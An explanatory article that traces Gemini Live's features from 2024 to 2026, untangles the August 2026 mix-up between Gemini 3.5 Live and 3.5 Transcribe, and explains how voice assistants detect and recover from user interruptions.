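# Gemini Live's August 2026 upgrade: interruptions, visuals and multiple languages

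## What is Gemini Live, and what could it do before August 2026?

Gemini Live is the spoken-conversation mode of Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Users start a live session in the Gemini app and talk, and the assistant answers aloud. They can pause and resume the conversation, keep talking while the phone is locked, or point the phone's camera at an object and ask about it. Google offers the mode more for open-ended talk than for single commands. For example, a user might think through a plan or work out what is wrong with a squeaky chair. Google launched Gemini Live in August 2024 and has since given it new AI models, more languages and links to other Google apps.

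On 26 August 2026, TechRadar's *Google just fixed one of the most annoying things* reported another upgrade, a new model called Gemini 3.5 Live that would cope better with interruptions, live visuals and mixed languages. According to the headline, Gemini Live could "finally" handle interruptions. The journalist, Graham Barlow, also wrote that it "currently lacks the ability to access and use other tools". Google's earlier announcements are enough to check both claims about what Gemini Live could do before that day.

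### The app, the live model and the Live API

Google uses the name "Live" for a feature of its app, a line of AI models and a service for programmers, so its announcements are easy to misread.

Gemini Live, the feature in the app, runs on a live model, the AI model that takes in the user's speech and produces the spoken reply. Google has replaced the live model several times without renaming the feature. From March 2026 the model was Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), describes a relative of the larger Gemini 3 Pro that accepts audio, images, video and text and returns audio and text. It can work with up to 128,000 tokens (the small units into which a model divides its input) at a time. The model also runs Search Live, a spoken version of Google Search.

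Outside developers use the Live API to build a live model into their own products, which people can use without the Gemini app. The developer's software streams sound and pictures to Google and receives speech back. *A developer's guide to Gemini Live API in Vertex AI* (Saboo and Akil, 2025) contrasts this with an ordinary web service, where a program sends a request and waits for the answer. With the Live API, the connection stays open and both sides can send data at any time. One of the guide's demonstrations is a customer-service agent that inspects an item the customer holds up to the camera and then processes a refund. Developers can choose among several models, which Google Cloud lists in its *Gemini Live API overview*.

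So developers can get a new model on a day when app users do not, and they may have settings that the app does not offer. Saboo and Akil describe one such setting, proactive audio, which lets a developer have the assistant listen silently until there is a reason to speak. Developer documentation is good evidence of what a live model can do, but weaker evidence of what Gemini Live users had.

### Two ways to build a voice assistant

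For years, developers have built voice assistants as a chain of three programs, called a cascade. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. Most practical systems still work this way, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), partly because a developer can replace one program without rebuilding the others.

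The delays add up, often to well beyond the fraction of a second that people leave between turns. *X-Talk* (2025) measured them in one such modular system. With a recogniser that began work only once the user had finished, the delay before the reply grew from roughly 0.6 seconds to about 3.7 seconds as the user's speech lengthened from 5 seconds to a minute. With recognisers that worked while the user was still talking, the recognition delay became very small and hardly depended on length, so a cascade can be quick if its parts overlap. These figures exclude the 500 milliseconds of silence that the system waits for before it treats the user as finished.

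A cascade also loses the speaker's tone of voice. Only text passes between the programs, as *TASTE2* (2026) points out, so emotion, intonation and speaking rate cannot affect what the language model writes. For example, "I'm fine" produces the same transcript whether the speaker is cheerful or close to tears.

A native audio model takes in sound and produces speech directly. Saboo and Akil, who work for Google, credit this design with cutting the delay, and write that it lets the model interpret tone, emotion and pace, so that a support agent can calm down a stressful call. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) give a similar account in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*. They report that OpenAI's speech-to-speech models responded faster than its earlier cascades and preserved details that transcription had lost. But the newer models still depended on a turn detector,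 a small separate program that guesses when the user has finished speaking. The conversation still went turn by turn, so replacing a cascade does not by itself make an assistant good at handling interruptions.

It doesn't get rid of delay either. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* cites the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which found that the model took 0.96 seconds to respond on its lowest "thinking" setting and 2.98 seconds on its highest, where its answers were much more accurate.

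It is also unclear how much such models use the tone they receive. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) defines a task's "acoustic surplus" as I(A;Y) − I(T;Y), the information that the audio A carries about the right answer Y minus the information that the transcript T carries about it. The surplus is close to zero for a factual question but should be substantial for sarcasm. Billa compared four speech models with cascades. For three of them, he could build a cascade around the same language model that the speech model contained, so that differences in reasoning would not be mistaken for differences in how the systems processed sound.

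Ultravox, an open model, sorted news stories by topic almost exactly as its matching cascade did. When both got a story wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than the open models. It scored 68.1% at spotting sarcasm in television clips, against 60.0% for the strongest cascade, but the two were level at about 52% when recognising emotions in dialogue from *Friends*. In a test of judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, loud background chatter cut Gemini's accuracy by 10.2 percentage points and the cascade's by 2.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model, and Billa tested its answers in text, so these results do not carry over to Gemini Live in 2026. They are still a reason not to assume that a model with native audio understands tone.

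In an intermediate design, the half-cascade, the model takes in sound directly but separate software synthesizes the speech. *Bring back the Half Cascade gemini-live-2.5-flash-preview model*, a post on Google's developer forum, complains that Google withdrew it. The post also recalls that Google's documentation once credited the half-cascade with "better performance and reliability in production environments, especially with tool use", and says that the sentence later disappeared without explanation. If that recollection is right, early native audio models were worse at operating other software, which would explain why Google's later announcements emphasize improvements in that area.

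### August 2024 to July 2026

Users could interrupt Gemini Live from launch. In the launch post of 13 August 2024, *Gemini makes your mobile device a powerful AI assistant*, Hsiao (2024) told users that they could "interrupt mid-response to dive deeper on a particular point". The first version spoke only English, in a choice of ten voices, and was available only to subscribers to the paid Gemini Advanced plan on Android phones. TechRadar alluded to interruptions in the title of its launch report, *Google Gemini Live is the first AI that almost encourages you to be rude* (2024). According to the same report, the ability to see through the phone's camera, which Google had demonstrated earlier that year, was still to come.

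On 3 October 2024, Walter (2024) announced in *New in Gemini* that Gemini Live would support more than 40 languages on Android. Users could have only two on any one device and had to choose them in a settings menu. In February 2025, Google told users by email that a new model could "better understand multiple languages, dialects or accents in a single Live chat", which is very close to what TechRadar presented as new eighteen months later. Barlow had also covered the February 2025 update, in TechRadar's *Free Gemini Live update brings better conversation skills and understanding of accents*, but could not pinpoint what had changed when he tried it. When he asked for translations of Spanish words, Gemini Live kept telling him that they were the names of towns in California or Michigan, though he allowed that his pronunciation might be to blame.

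Gemini Live began as an audio-only feature. By the spring of 2025, according to Google's *Share your camera and screen in Gemini Live conversations* (2025), users could also discuss images, files and YouTube videos with it. Live pictures arrived in stages:

- In March 2025 Google began to roll out camera and screen sharing.
- On 7 April, as Sheth (2025), in *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing*, announced, everyone with a Pixel 9 or Galaxy S25 phone got it.
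- Later that month Google made it free for nearly all Android users, as Engadget's *Gemini live video and screen sharing is now free for Android users* reported.
- In May, with Google's *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*, the company extended it to iPhones, also free.

TechRadar's *Gemini Live is now free for everyone on Android and iOS* covered the last of these steps. In August 2025, Google let the assistant highlight objects on the phone's screen while the camera was on, such as the right tool in a toolbox. Any news about live visuals in August 2026 could therefore only be about how well they worked.

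On 12 December 2025 Google released an updated Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio model and began to bring it to Gemini Live. In *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*, Xu and Sainath reported that it was better at drawing on earlier parts of a conversation. They also wrote that the release brought native audio to Search Live "for the first time", but did not say this of Gemini Live, which suggests that Gemini Live already had it. Google Cloud tells developers in *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* that speakers can change languages with this model without any setup, so the two-language menu of 2024 was no longer a limit of the technology.

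Gemini 3.1 Flash Live replaced the previous model on 26 March 2026. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Wu and Ding (2026) promised app users faster replies and a model that could follow the thread of a conversation for twice as long. They called the model "inherently multilingual". Developers got it the same day, as a preview through the Live API. In *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Fortin and Schaeff (2026) promised developers support for more than 90 languages and better separation of speech from noises such as traffic or a television.

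Five months before TechRadar's report, one report of that launch had already described a fix for interruptions. Humphrey (2026), in *Google just fixed the biggest issue I've had with Gemini Live conversations*, wrote that Gemini Live could struggle when the user hesitated, stuttered or tried to interrupt, and that Google had designed the new model "to fix exactly that". Wu and Ding were more careful. Their post mentions interruptions only once, in describing a benchmark, and makes no promise about them to users of the app. Humphrey wrote on launch day and reported no test of the new model. But he had used Gemini Live, and his complaint about the old model is the best support from this period for the word "finally", because it shows that people could interrupt but that it did not always go well.

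In May 2026 Google redesigned the Gemini app. Until then, users had to tap a Live button to hold a spoken conversation, according to Engadget's *Google's redesigned Gemini comes with a new interface and AI models*. The redesign put Gemini Live inside the main app, so users could switch between typing and talking. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) also said that the company had rebuilt the microphone function so that users could think aloud "without getting cut off mid-thought". The problem there was the software interrupting the user, the reverse of the one in TechRadar's headline. A separate model for live translation, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, followed in June.

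### Could Gemini Live use other tools?

TechRadar's statement about tools was wrong as written. The 2024 launch post is unclear, because Hsiao presented the links to Gmail, Keep and other Google apps as features of Gemini in general. But in May 2025, Google announced that it was starting to connect Maps, Calendar, Tasks and Keep to Gemini Live itself. The Calendar, Keep and Tasks connections were working by that August, according to Google's post *Gemini Live*. In the post's examples, a user could talk through the week's appointments and have the assistant set a reminder to collect a prescription, or discuss a recipe and have it add the ingredients to a shopping list. Google promised connections to Messages, Phone and Clock later.

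Adding an item to a list in Keep requires function calling, in which a model sends a request to outside software to do something. Xu and Sainath reported that Google's December 2025 model was better at recognising when it needed to fetch fresh information during a conversation, and Fortin and Schaeff reported a further improvement in function calling in March 2026, especially in noisy places.

Barlow's sentence would have been fair if it had been narrower. *Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk* (Oberoi, 2026), published the same day as his article, listed features that Gemini Live users were only then getting. They could ask it to search, summarise, archive or delete their Gmail messages, and to give them a spoken briefing on the day ahead. Subscribers to Google AI Pro or a higher plan could also use it to hand longer jobs to Gemini Spark, Google's agent for multi-step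 tasks such as planning a week of dinners and writing the grocery list.

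## What did Google release in August 2026?

On 26 August 2026 Google launched Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, a speech-to-text model, and added productivity features to Gemini Live. It did not launch Gemini 3.5 Live, the model in TechRadar's report. Google had told journalists that it was coming that day, and corrected this only after some had published. Google publicly released its next live model, Gemini 3.8 Live, on 15 September.

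### The model that did not launch

In TechRadar, Barlow reported that Gemini 3.5 Live was replacing the 3.1 model. Other journalists made the same mistake. An early version of The Verge's *Google’s new AI transcription edits out your ‘ums’ and ‘ahs’*, preserved in a news feed, presented Gemini 3.5 Live, 3.5 Live Experimental and 3.5 Transcribe as new models. The website tbreak wrote that Transcribe was launching alongside the other two. It may have taken the claim from The Verge, which it cites on another point.

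The Verge then corrected its story in an update dated 26 August. Google had told the outlet after publication that it was not launching the two Live models yet, and gave no new date. According to the update, Google had mentioned both models in information it supplied before publication, but now said it was announcing only Transcribe. The update is the best evidence about what happened that day, because The Verge was describing its own dealings with Google and correcting its own mistake.

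According to the corrected story, Google had also promised that Gemini 3.5 Live would be better at handling mid-sentence interruptions, recognising languages and processing live visuals. Gemini 3.5 Live Experimental would also describe its progress aloud, step by step, while it reasoned through a harder task. TechRadar reported the same three improvements that Google promised for 3.5 Live, so Barlow was probably working from the same briefing. If so, TechRadar accurately reported what Google had told journalists but was wrong about what Google had launched.

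Android Authority also changed its story, but explained less. According to a note at the end of *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026), the site updated the post "to remove reference to future Gemini models not yet launching". The site did not name the models, but after The Verge's correction there is little doubt which ones it meant. Parts of the older version seem to remain. The headline still refers to improving "real-time dialogue", which is not what a transcription model is for, and the summary still mentions new "models" in the plural. The story is timed at noon in New York, an hour before Google's own post, so Android Authority probably also had the material in advance.

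By then the uncorrected version had spread. On the morning of 27 August in Taiwan, *Google Gemini Live 大幅升級* ("major upgrade for Google Gemini Live"; 何, 2026) repeated TechRadar's account. The article stated that Google had moved Gemini Live to Gemini 3.5 Live and that developers could already use 3.5 Live Experimental through Google's programming tools. Google's correction to The Verge contradicts both statements.

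The same article illustrates the new visual ability with the Gemini app for Mac, where users could speak a command about what was on the screen and have the app summarise a file or create an image at the cursor. 9to5Google describes a Mac app feature like this, called Speak to Window, but credits it to Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, which hands jobs such as file analysis and image generation to other Gemini models. The example therefore probably involves dictation on a Mac, using a model that Google did launch, rather than a conversation in Gemini Live.

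Google's documents from that day fit The Verge's correction. The announcement, *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (Melendo Casado and Leonhard, 2026), is about speech-to-text. Google also published a model card, which describes a model's limitations and safety results. Its title, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (Google DeepMind, 2026), lists three models but not Gemini 3.5 Live. The omission is not proof, since Google could have planned a separate card for Gemini 3.5 Live.

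The names are easy to confuse. "Transcribe Live" is the version of Transcribe that works while a person is still speaking, and "Live Translate" is the translation model from June. Neither is a model for talking with an assistant. TuttoAndroid's *Google ha annunciato il modello Gemini 3.5 Transcribe e grosse novità* (2026), an Italian report that linked to Google's post, correctly presented Transcribe as the day's new model but called it "Gemini 3.5 Live Transcribe" in places.

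### Gemini 3.5 Transcribe

Transcribe replaces Chirp 3, Google's previous transcription model. It edits the transcript by removing fillers such as "um", adding formatting and accounting for speakers who correct themselves, as in tbreak's example of someone dictating "let's meet Tuesday — no, Wednesday". Users can also change the text by voice, for example to fix a spelling or rewrite a passage in another style.

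The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of words the software replaces with a wrong word, D is the number it leaves out, I is the number it adds, and N is the number of words in a correct transcript. According to tbreak, Artificial Analysis measured an average rate of 4.0% (about one error in every 25 words) for speech that Transcribe processed as it arrived and 2.6% (about one in every 38) for recordings.

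Live speech is harder to transcribe, probably because the software has to choose words before the speaker finishes the sentence. The gap was smaller on FLEURS, a multilingual speech benchmark, where 9to5Google gives error rates of 5.50% for live speech and 5.04% otherwise, both better than Chirp 3's. Transcribe also produces the final text in 70% less time than Chirp 3.

Google's developer documentation, *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, says that the model detects more than 85 languages and handles code-switching, in which a speaker moves between languages. Developers can give it a list of unusual names or technical terms to recognize. In recordings, it can mark when each word occurs and which of up to three people is speaking. Android Authority reports that support for more than three speakers is experimental.

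Transcribe seems to overlap partly with the upgrade that TechRadar described, since it handles mixed languages and sentences that change direction. But handling interruptions in Gemini Live takes more than tidying the text of a self-correction such as "Tuesday, no, Wednesday", which is all Transcribe has to do. When a user speaks over the assistant, it has to detect the new speech, stop talking and respond, and a speech-to-text model does not do this by itself.

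Google made Transcribe available in several places:

- **The Gemini app for Mac.** All users could dictate in English from 26 August, according to The Verge.
- **Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android.** Transcribe runs a dictation feature called Rambler in some countries and languages. According to tbreak, Rambler needs a Pixel 11, so most Android users could not try it.
- **Antigravity, Google's software-development tool.** Speech Technology's *Google Releases Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* reports that the model uses the screen and chat history there to get file names right.
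- **Google's services for developers and businesses.** Both groups got a public preview.

Google promised the Chrome browser for later, with dictation in any text field on the web.

### Did Transcribe reach Gemini Live?

Android Authority gives a different list, reporting that Transcribe is rolling out "for everyone" in the Gemini app, Gboard, Gmail, Keep and Docs, as well as Gemini Live and Search Live. If that were right, Gemini Live would have received a new speech model on 26 August after all, though not the one TechRadar named.

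Android Authority's inclusion of Gemini Live among the places where people could use Transcribe is probably wrong. The Verge, TuttoAndroid, tbreak and Speech Technology don't include it in their descriptions of where Transcribe was available. Speech Technology names "the Gemini app", which contains Gemini Live on phones, but The Verge and tbreak specify the Mac app. An earlier paragraph in Android Authority's article has another list that agrees with the other outlets, which names Rambler, Antigravity, the Mac app and eventually Chrome. The phrase "for everyone" also seems inconsistent with a keyboard feature that was available only in certain countries.

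The longer list makes more sense as a leftover from the unedited story, where it could have described the rollout of Gemini 3.5 Live. Search Live and Gemini Live already ran on a live model. Three weeks later, *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026) named in its headline three products from that list that use Google's new live model. This explanation accounts for both the odd list and the note about removed models, but Android Authority has not confirmed it.

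### What Gemini Live users received

Google announced the changes to Gemini Live in a separate post, *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* (Joshi, 2026). Joshi, who directs product management for Gemini Live, called the changes a "major productivity upgrade" and reported that 63% of Gemini users talk to the assistant out loud. The post covers four additions, and the technology news site Thurrott reported which of them were limited to the United States.

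| Feature | What it does in Gemini Live | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark | Carries out long or scheduled jobs in Docs, Sheets, Drive and on the web | US subscribers to Google AI Pro or a higher plan |
| Daily Brief | Gives a spoken digest of the day from Gmail and Calendar | US subscribers to Google AI Plus or a higher plan |
| Gmail control | Searches, summarises, stars, archives and deletes messages | All Gemini Live users worldwide |
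| Personal Intelligence | Draws on past conversations and on apps such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube | All Gemini Live users worldwide |

Spark makes the biggest difference to what a conversation can produce. It can keep working for days or weeks, even after the user closes the app. A user might talk through a half-formed idea on a walk and later find an outline of it in Google Docs.

Joshi also describes a morning in which the features work together. The user asks what the day looks like, and Gemini Live mentions some school newsletters and sports schedules in the inbox. The user then asks it to find the invitations, add the events to the family calendar and include driving times. Gemini Live passes that job to Spark, which does it in the background while the user gets ready.

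With Personal Intelligence, users can refer to things they have not explained in the current conversation. Joshi's examples are a recipe the user discussed with Gemini the day before and the name of a restaurant from last summer's trip to New York. Users have to connect their apps first. Oberoi notes that the memory setting must also be on and that both controls are in the app's Personal Intelligence settings.

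Google had already introduced Spark and Daily Brief in May, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out, and the August upgrade let people reach them by voice. The Next Web also considered the subscription tiers more important than the features, because the most capable part of the upgrade required one of the more expensive plans.

None of the four features needs a new live model, because they connect Gemini Live to other services, which the model already in the app could use through function calling. In the post, Joshi does not name a live model or promise better handling of interruptions, camera images or mixed languages. Joshi's promise of "a single, unbroken conversation" means that users need not choose between Spark, Daily Brief and an inbox search before they speak, and does not cover whether the assistant stops when someone talks over it.

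Gemini Live got a substantial upgrade on 26 August, and a reader who opened the app after seeing TechRadar's headline might well have found something new. But the app was probably still running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the model from March.

### Gemini 3.8 Live

Twenty days later, on 15 September, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) presented the two new models as Google's "most advanced live dialogue models yet". Li described them as following Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and did not mention a 3.5 Live in between.

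On the same day, Google introduced both Live models to developers, along with the transcription model from August, in *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026).

According to Li's headline, Gemini Live uses Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, so tests of the plain Gemini 3.8 Live may not reflect what users of the app hear.

The two models differ in how they deal with hard questions. A voice assistant that reasons for longer usually keeps the user waiting, as Gemini 3.1 Flash Live did on its highest thinking setting. Extended Thinking is Google's attempt to avoid that pause. Google DeepMind's product page, *Live dialogue*, describes a model that works on background tasks and reasons through complex questions while it continues to speak. Wheatley (2026) also put this ability in the headline, *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live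 supports real-time reasoning*.

The product page also describes a model that can interpret visual input, distinguish speech meant for it from background chatter, and detect when to talk and when to stay silent. These claims are similar to those in the August briefing.

### Did Gemini 3.5 Live become Gemini 3.8 Live?

In August, Google told The Verge about two Gemini 3.5 Live models, then said that they were not launching yet. Three weeks later, in September, it released Live models under a new number. These are probably the same models; this is an inference, but considerable evidence supports it.

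The line-up Google had planned to announce in August closely matches the one it offered developers in September. Both included a live model, a version that reasoned while speaking (described in August as more experimental), and Transcribe. Only the names of the first two had changed. The descriptions of the reasoning versions are also similar, as 3.5 Live Experimental would have narrated its progress on a complex task, and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking keeps talking while it works on one.

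The timing also supports this. Three weeks is very little time to start and finish a new model, so Google must have been well into developing Gemini 3.8 Live when it briefed journalists about 3.5 Live. Google also said in August that the models were not launching "yet", which suggests they were postponed rather than cancelled.

But the similarities would also exist if Google had replaced one model with another. Google was likely to promise better handling of interruptions and better use of the camera in any successor to Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, because users had complained about how Gemini Live handled interruptions and Google had been working on both for years.

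The new number may also reflect a newer underlying model. Android Authority noted in August that Google had already released Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 models, so a live model numbered 3.5 would have looked outdated at launch. Google could have changed only the label, or it could have rebuilt the live model on a newer Gemini model and numbered it accordingly. Transcribe kept the number 3.5 in September, so Google did not renumber all its new audio models, although it had less reason to rename one that was already on sale.

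Gemini 3.8 Live is very likely the product that Google had meant to launch in August, but it is much less certain to be the same trained model. So Google's promises about Gemini 3.5 Live cannot count as findings about 3.8 Live, and a good test result for 3.8 Live would not show that the August model had worked.

The Verge reports no explanation from Google for the delay. The model may have needed more work, or someone may have put it in the August briefing by mistake when Google intended to launch it later.

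Google has since moved on to the Gemini 4 generation and reportedly released Gemini 4 Live on 2 December. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*, which collects companies' product announcements, shows that access to the new models varies by product. Developers could use one of them, Gemini 4 Neon, through the paid tier of the Gemini API, while in Antigravity it was available to paying AI Pro and Ultra subscribers. Those terms apply to Neon, and access to Gemini 4 Live in the Gemini app may differ.

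## How does a voice assistant handle being interrupted?

When a user talks over a voice assistant, the software has a fraction of a second to notice the speech and decide whether to stop. It also has to deal with a reply that may already run several seconds ahead of what the user has heard. Engineers call this barge-in, and it takes six steps:

1. Remove the assistant's own voice from the microphone signal.
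2. Detect that someone is speaking.
3. Decide whether the speech is meant for the assistant.
4. Stop the sound coming out of the loudspeaker.
5. Cancel the part of the reply that the model has not finished.
6. Trim the record of the conversation to what the user heard.

The first step is general engineering. Google describes how it handles the other steps in its Live API documentation for developers, though the Gemini Live app may use different settings.

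### Hearing the user over the assistant

A phone's microphone picks up the assistant's voice from the phone's loudspeaker. If nothing removed that sound, the assistant would keep interrupting itself. Echo cancellation, a technique much older than AI assistants, solves most of the problem. The phone has an exact copy of the sound it is about to play, x. Software estimates how the loudspeaker and the room will change x on its way to the microphone, then subtracts the estimated echo from what the microphone records, y. This leaves e = y − h∗x, where h is the estimated effect of the loudspeaker and room, and ∗ means applying that effect to x. With a good estimate, e contains the user's voice and other noises in the room but very little of the assistant.

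The echo changes when the user moves the phone or turns up the volume, so the software has to keep updating its estimate of the echo. This is hardest during an interruption, because the user's voice is mixed with the echo that the software is trying to measure. Sound can also linger in a room for a second or two after playback stops, and some developers make speech detection less sensitive during that time. Phones and web browsers usually include echo cancellation, so they can remove echo before the audio reaches Google's servers.

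Next, voice activity detection checks from moment to moment whether someone is speaking. In the Live API, this runs on Google's server unless the developer turns it off. The app keeps sending microphone audio while the assistant talks, and Google's *Live API best practices* recommends sending it in pieces of 20 to 40 milliseconds to keep delays short.

Developers can adjust how sensitive the detector is to the start and end of speech. Google's *Live API* reference lists a high and a low setting for each, with high as the default for both. High sensitivity to the start of speech makes the server more likely to treat a sound as speech. High sensitivity to the end makes it quicker to treat the user as finished. Developers can also set how long a silence must last before the server ends the user's turn. The default is about 800 milliseconds, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*.

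Google's documents define another setting, prefix padding, in two different ways. The guide defines it as the amount of earlier audio that the server includes once it detects speech, so that the first syllable is not lost. The reference defines it as how long speech must last before the server registers that it has started. A higher value would stop a cough from interrupting the assistant only under the second definition. The guide covers newer models, so it is probably the better authority, but its sample code sets the silence duration to 100 milliseconds, which the guide itself describes as too low.

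By default, the Live API ends the reply as soon as it detects any speech, without first taking the third step of deciding whether the speech is meant for the assistant. Developers can switch interruptions off, but then the assistant finishes every reply regardless of what the user says.

The proactive audio setting covers part of this step by letting the assistant stay silent when speech is not relevant, such as speech from a television. But Google describes it as a way for the model to decline to reply, which is different from continuing to talk while the television is on. The setting does not work with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the March 2026 model.

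### Stopping the reply

When the detector picks up speech during a reply, the server cancels and discards whatever the model is still generating. It also sends the app a message that the user has interrupted.

The app needs this message because the model produces speech faster than the app plays it. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API reference*, the server sends content as quickly as it can, and the app may store it and play it at normal speed. Several seconds of speech can therefore be waiting in the app when the user interrupts. Cancelling the reply on the server doesn't delete that stored speech, so Google tells developers to delete it immediately. Otherwise the assistant keeps talking over the user after the model has stopped.

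For example, a user might ask for a potato bake recipe, and the full reply would last 30 seconds. The user starts to say "make it vegan" 3.8 seconds into the reply. By then, the model has generated 12 seconds of it, and the server has sent all 12 to the app. The app stops playing the reply at 4 seconds.

| Part of the reply | What it contains | Where it is when the user speaks | What should happen to it |
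|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 seconds | Melt the butter and soften the onions | The user has heard it | Keep it in the record |
| 4–12 seconds | Heat the oven to 200 degrees, stir in the cream, pour it over the potatoes | In the app, waiting to play | Delete it from the app and from the record |
| 12–30 seconds | Baking time and how to serve the dish | Nowhere, because the model has not generated it | Cancel it |

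If "make it vegan" takes one second, the user finishes at 4.8 seconds. By default, the server waits for 800 milliseconds of silence, so it treats the turn as over at about 5.6 seconds and can then start the new reply. Developers can shorten this wait by having the app detect the end of speech and tell the server immediately, while the server still detects the start.

With a correctly trimmed record, the assistant might say, "Use olive oil instead of butter. Then heat the oven to 200 degrees and stir in some oat cream." It changes the step the user has heard, then continues with the rest.

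Without trimming, the record shows that the assistant has already mentioned the oven temperature and the cream. The model might then reply, "Swap the butter for olive oil and the cream for oat cream, then bake for 40 minutes." The user has not heard about any cream and never learns how hot the oven should be. If the software instead trims too much and deletes the whole unfinished reply, the assistant may start again from the onions.

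### Does Google keep what the user heard?

After an interruption, Google trims the session history to what the server has already sent to the app, though ideally it would keep only what the user heard. In the recipe example, the history would keep all 12 seconds, although the user heard only 4. The Live API stores the conversation as audio, at about 25 tokens per second, so the history would contain about 300 tokens of the recipe instead of 100.

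A developer's recording shows that this gap occurs in practice. The forum thread *Livekit interrupt logic* describes a marketing agent, built on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, whose voice kept breaking off mid-word. The agent used LiveKit, software that can connect voice models to telephone calls. The developer compared the audio Gemini had sent with the audio on the call and found that Gemini had sent speech well past the point where the caller interrupted. LiveKit had discarded the speech after that point.

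The developer asked for a way to play the rest of the speech. According to a reply in the thread, LiveKit deliberately discards it so that the agent's record matches what the caller understood. But the recording does not show how much of the unheard speech stayed in Gemini's own history on Google's server.

Google may do better than its stated rule. According to Google Cloud, the server sometimes assumes that the app is playing speech at normal speed, and waits for playback to finish before it marks a turn as complete. The server could therefore estimate that only 4 seconds of the recipe had played, but Google does not say whether it uses such an estimate to trim the history. The app cannot easily correct the history, since none of the five types of message it can send reports how much the user heard. A developer could add a text note about where playback stopped, but sending one interrupts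 any reply the model is generating.

The record also has to reflect what the user meant. *DuplexLedger* (2026), a test of memory in speech agents, includes cases where the user interrupts to correct a detail and the agent should replace the old value with the new one. In the recipe example, the assistant should still remember "vegan" when the user asks for a dessert ten minutes later. The test also checks that agents do not store a "yes" or "okay" as a new fact, or treat a remark to a bystander as part of the task.

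Even with an accurate record, the assistant has to choose how to continue. Salimi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IHBench*, distinguish six kinds of interruption in customer-service calls, each of which needs a different recovery:

- After a new detail or a quick question, the agent should deal with it and then return to the task.
- An impatient caller wants the agent to skip the explanation.
- A correction calls for the new value, without an argument.
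- If the caller changes the subject, the agent should answer and then steer back.
- Pushback, such as a refusal to give personal details over the phone, calls for reassurance and an alternative.
- After a brief "mm-hm", the agent should continue from the exact word where it stopped.

"Make it vegan" is an interruption of the first kind, so the assistant has to stop immediately and then finish the recipe with that change.

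### What happens to unfinished tasks?

A user may interrupt just after a live model has sent a request, known as a function call, to other software. Suppose the assistant was also adding the recipe's ingredients to a shopping list when the user said "make it vegan". In the Live API, the server discards any pending function calls and sends their IDs to the app. The app should then not carry out those calls, so ingredients such as butter are not added to the list.

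If the app has already added the butter, it "may attempt to undo" the action, according to Google Cloud. Developers have to write the undo code themselves. That code can easily remove an item from a list, but it cannot take back an email that someone has read.

Handling interruptions has become more complicated as Google has moved function calls into the background. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live waits for the result of a function call before it responds, while Gemini 3.8 Live can keep talking as the call runs. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* gives the example of a user who asks for a flight, hears that the assistant is booking it, and asks for the time in New York while the booking continues.

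The user in that example speaks after the assistant has finished its sentence, so there is no interruption. Google's documentation does not make clear what happens if the user says "great, thanks" over the words "I'm booking your ticket now". Under the general rule, this would cancel the booking. But Google Cloud also describes function calls as completely independent of turns in the conversation, which suggests that the booking would still go through. A developer whose agent handles bookings or payments would need to test this.

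A finished task can also interrupt the user. With Gemini 3.8 Live, developers can have the model announce a result at once, wait for a pause, or say nothing until the user asks. With the first option, if a flight booking comes through before the assistant has answered a question about New York, it announces the booking and never answers the question. Google Cloud advises developers to use that option only for critical alerts. It also recommends that the assistant tell the user when a task will take time, because people who hear nothing tend to say "hello?", which may lead the model to request the same booking twice.

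### Sounds that should not interrupt

Detecting speech is easier than working out its purpose. The right reaction depends on who is speaking, to whom and why, so the same sound can need different reactions at different moments.

| Case | Example | What the assistant should do | Why simple detection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backchannel | "Mm-hm" during an explanation | Keep talking | It is real speech from the user |
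| Pause in mid-thought | "Remind me to call… Anna" | Keep listening | Silence looks like the end of a turn |
| Television | A newsreader in the background | Ignore it | It is real speech from a person |
| Second person | "Did you feed the cat?", to a housemate | Keep talking, or stay silent | It is the user's own voice |

**Backchannels** cause trouble because the assistant can resume from the wrong point. If the user in the recipe example says "mm-hm" after 4 seconds instead of "make it vegan", and the server treats this as an interruption, it cancels the rest of the recipe and the model has to generate a continuation. If the record hasn't been trimmed, the model may continue from 12 seconds, and the user misses the oven temperature and the cream. Even when Salimi and colleagues gave models a history that ended exactly where the user cut in, recent Gemini models usually failed to continue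 properly after a backchannel.

The LiveKit developer had a similar problem, with callers' short filler words stopping the agent too easily. Another participant, who had noticed little difference after changing Google's detection settings, suggested LiveKit's own turn detector, but it did not officially support Kannada, which the developer's callers mixed with English. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), which introduces a French test of spoken dialogue, predicts that pause handling depends only weakly on language, because a model mainly has to notice silence, and that interruption handling depends on it most, because the model has to understand the new request.

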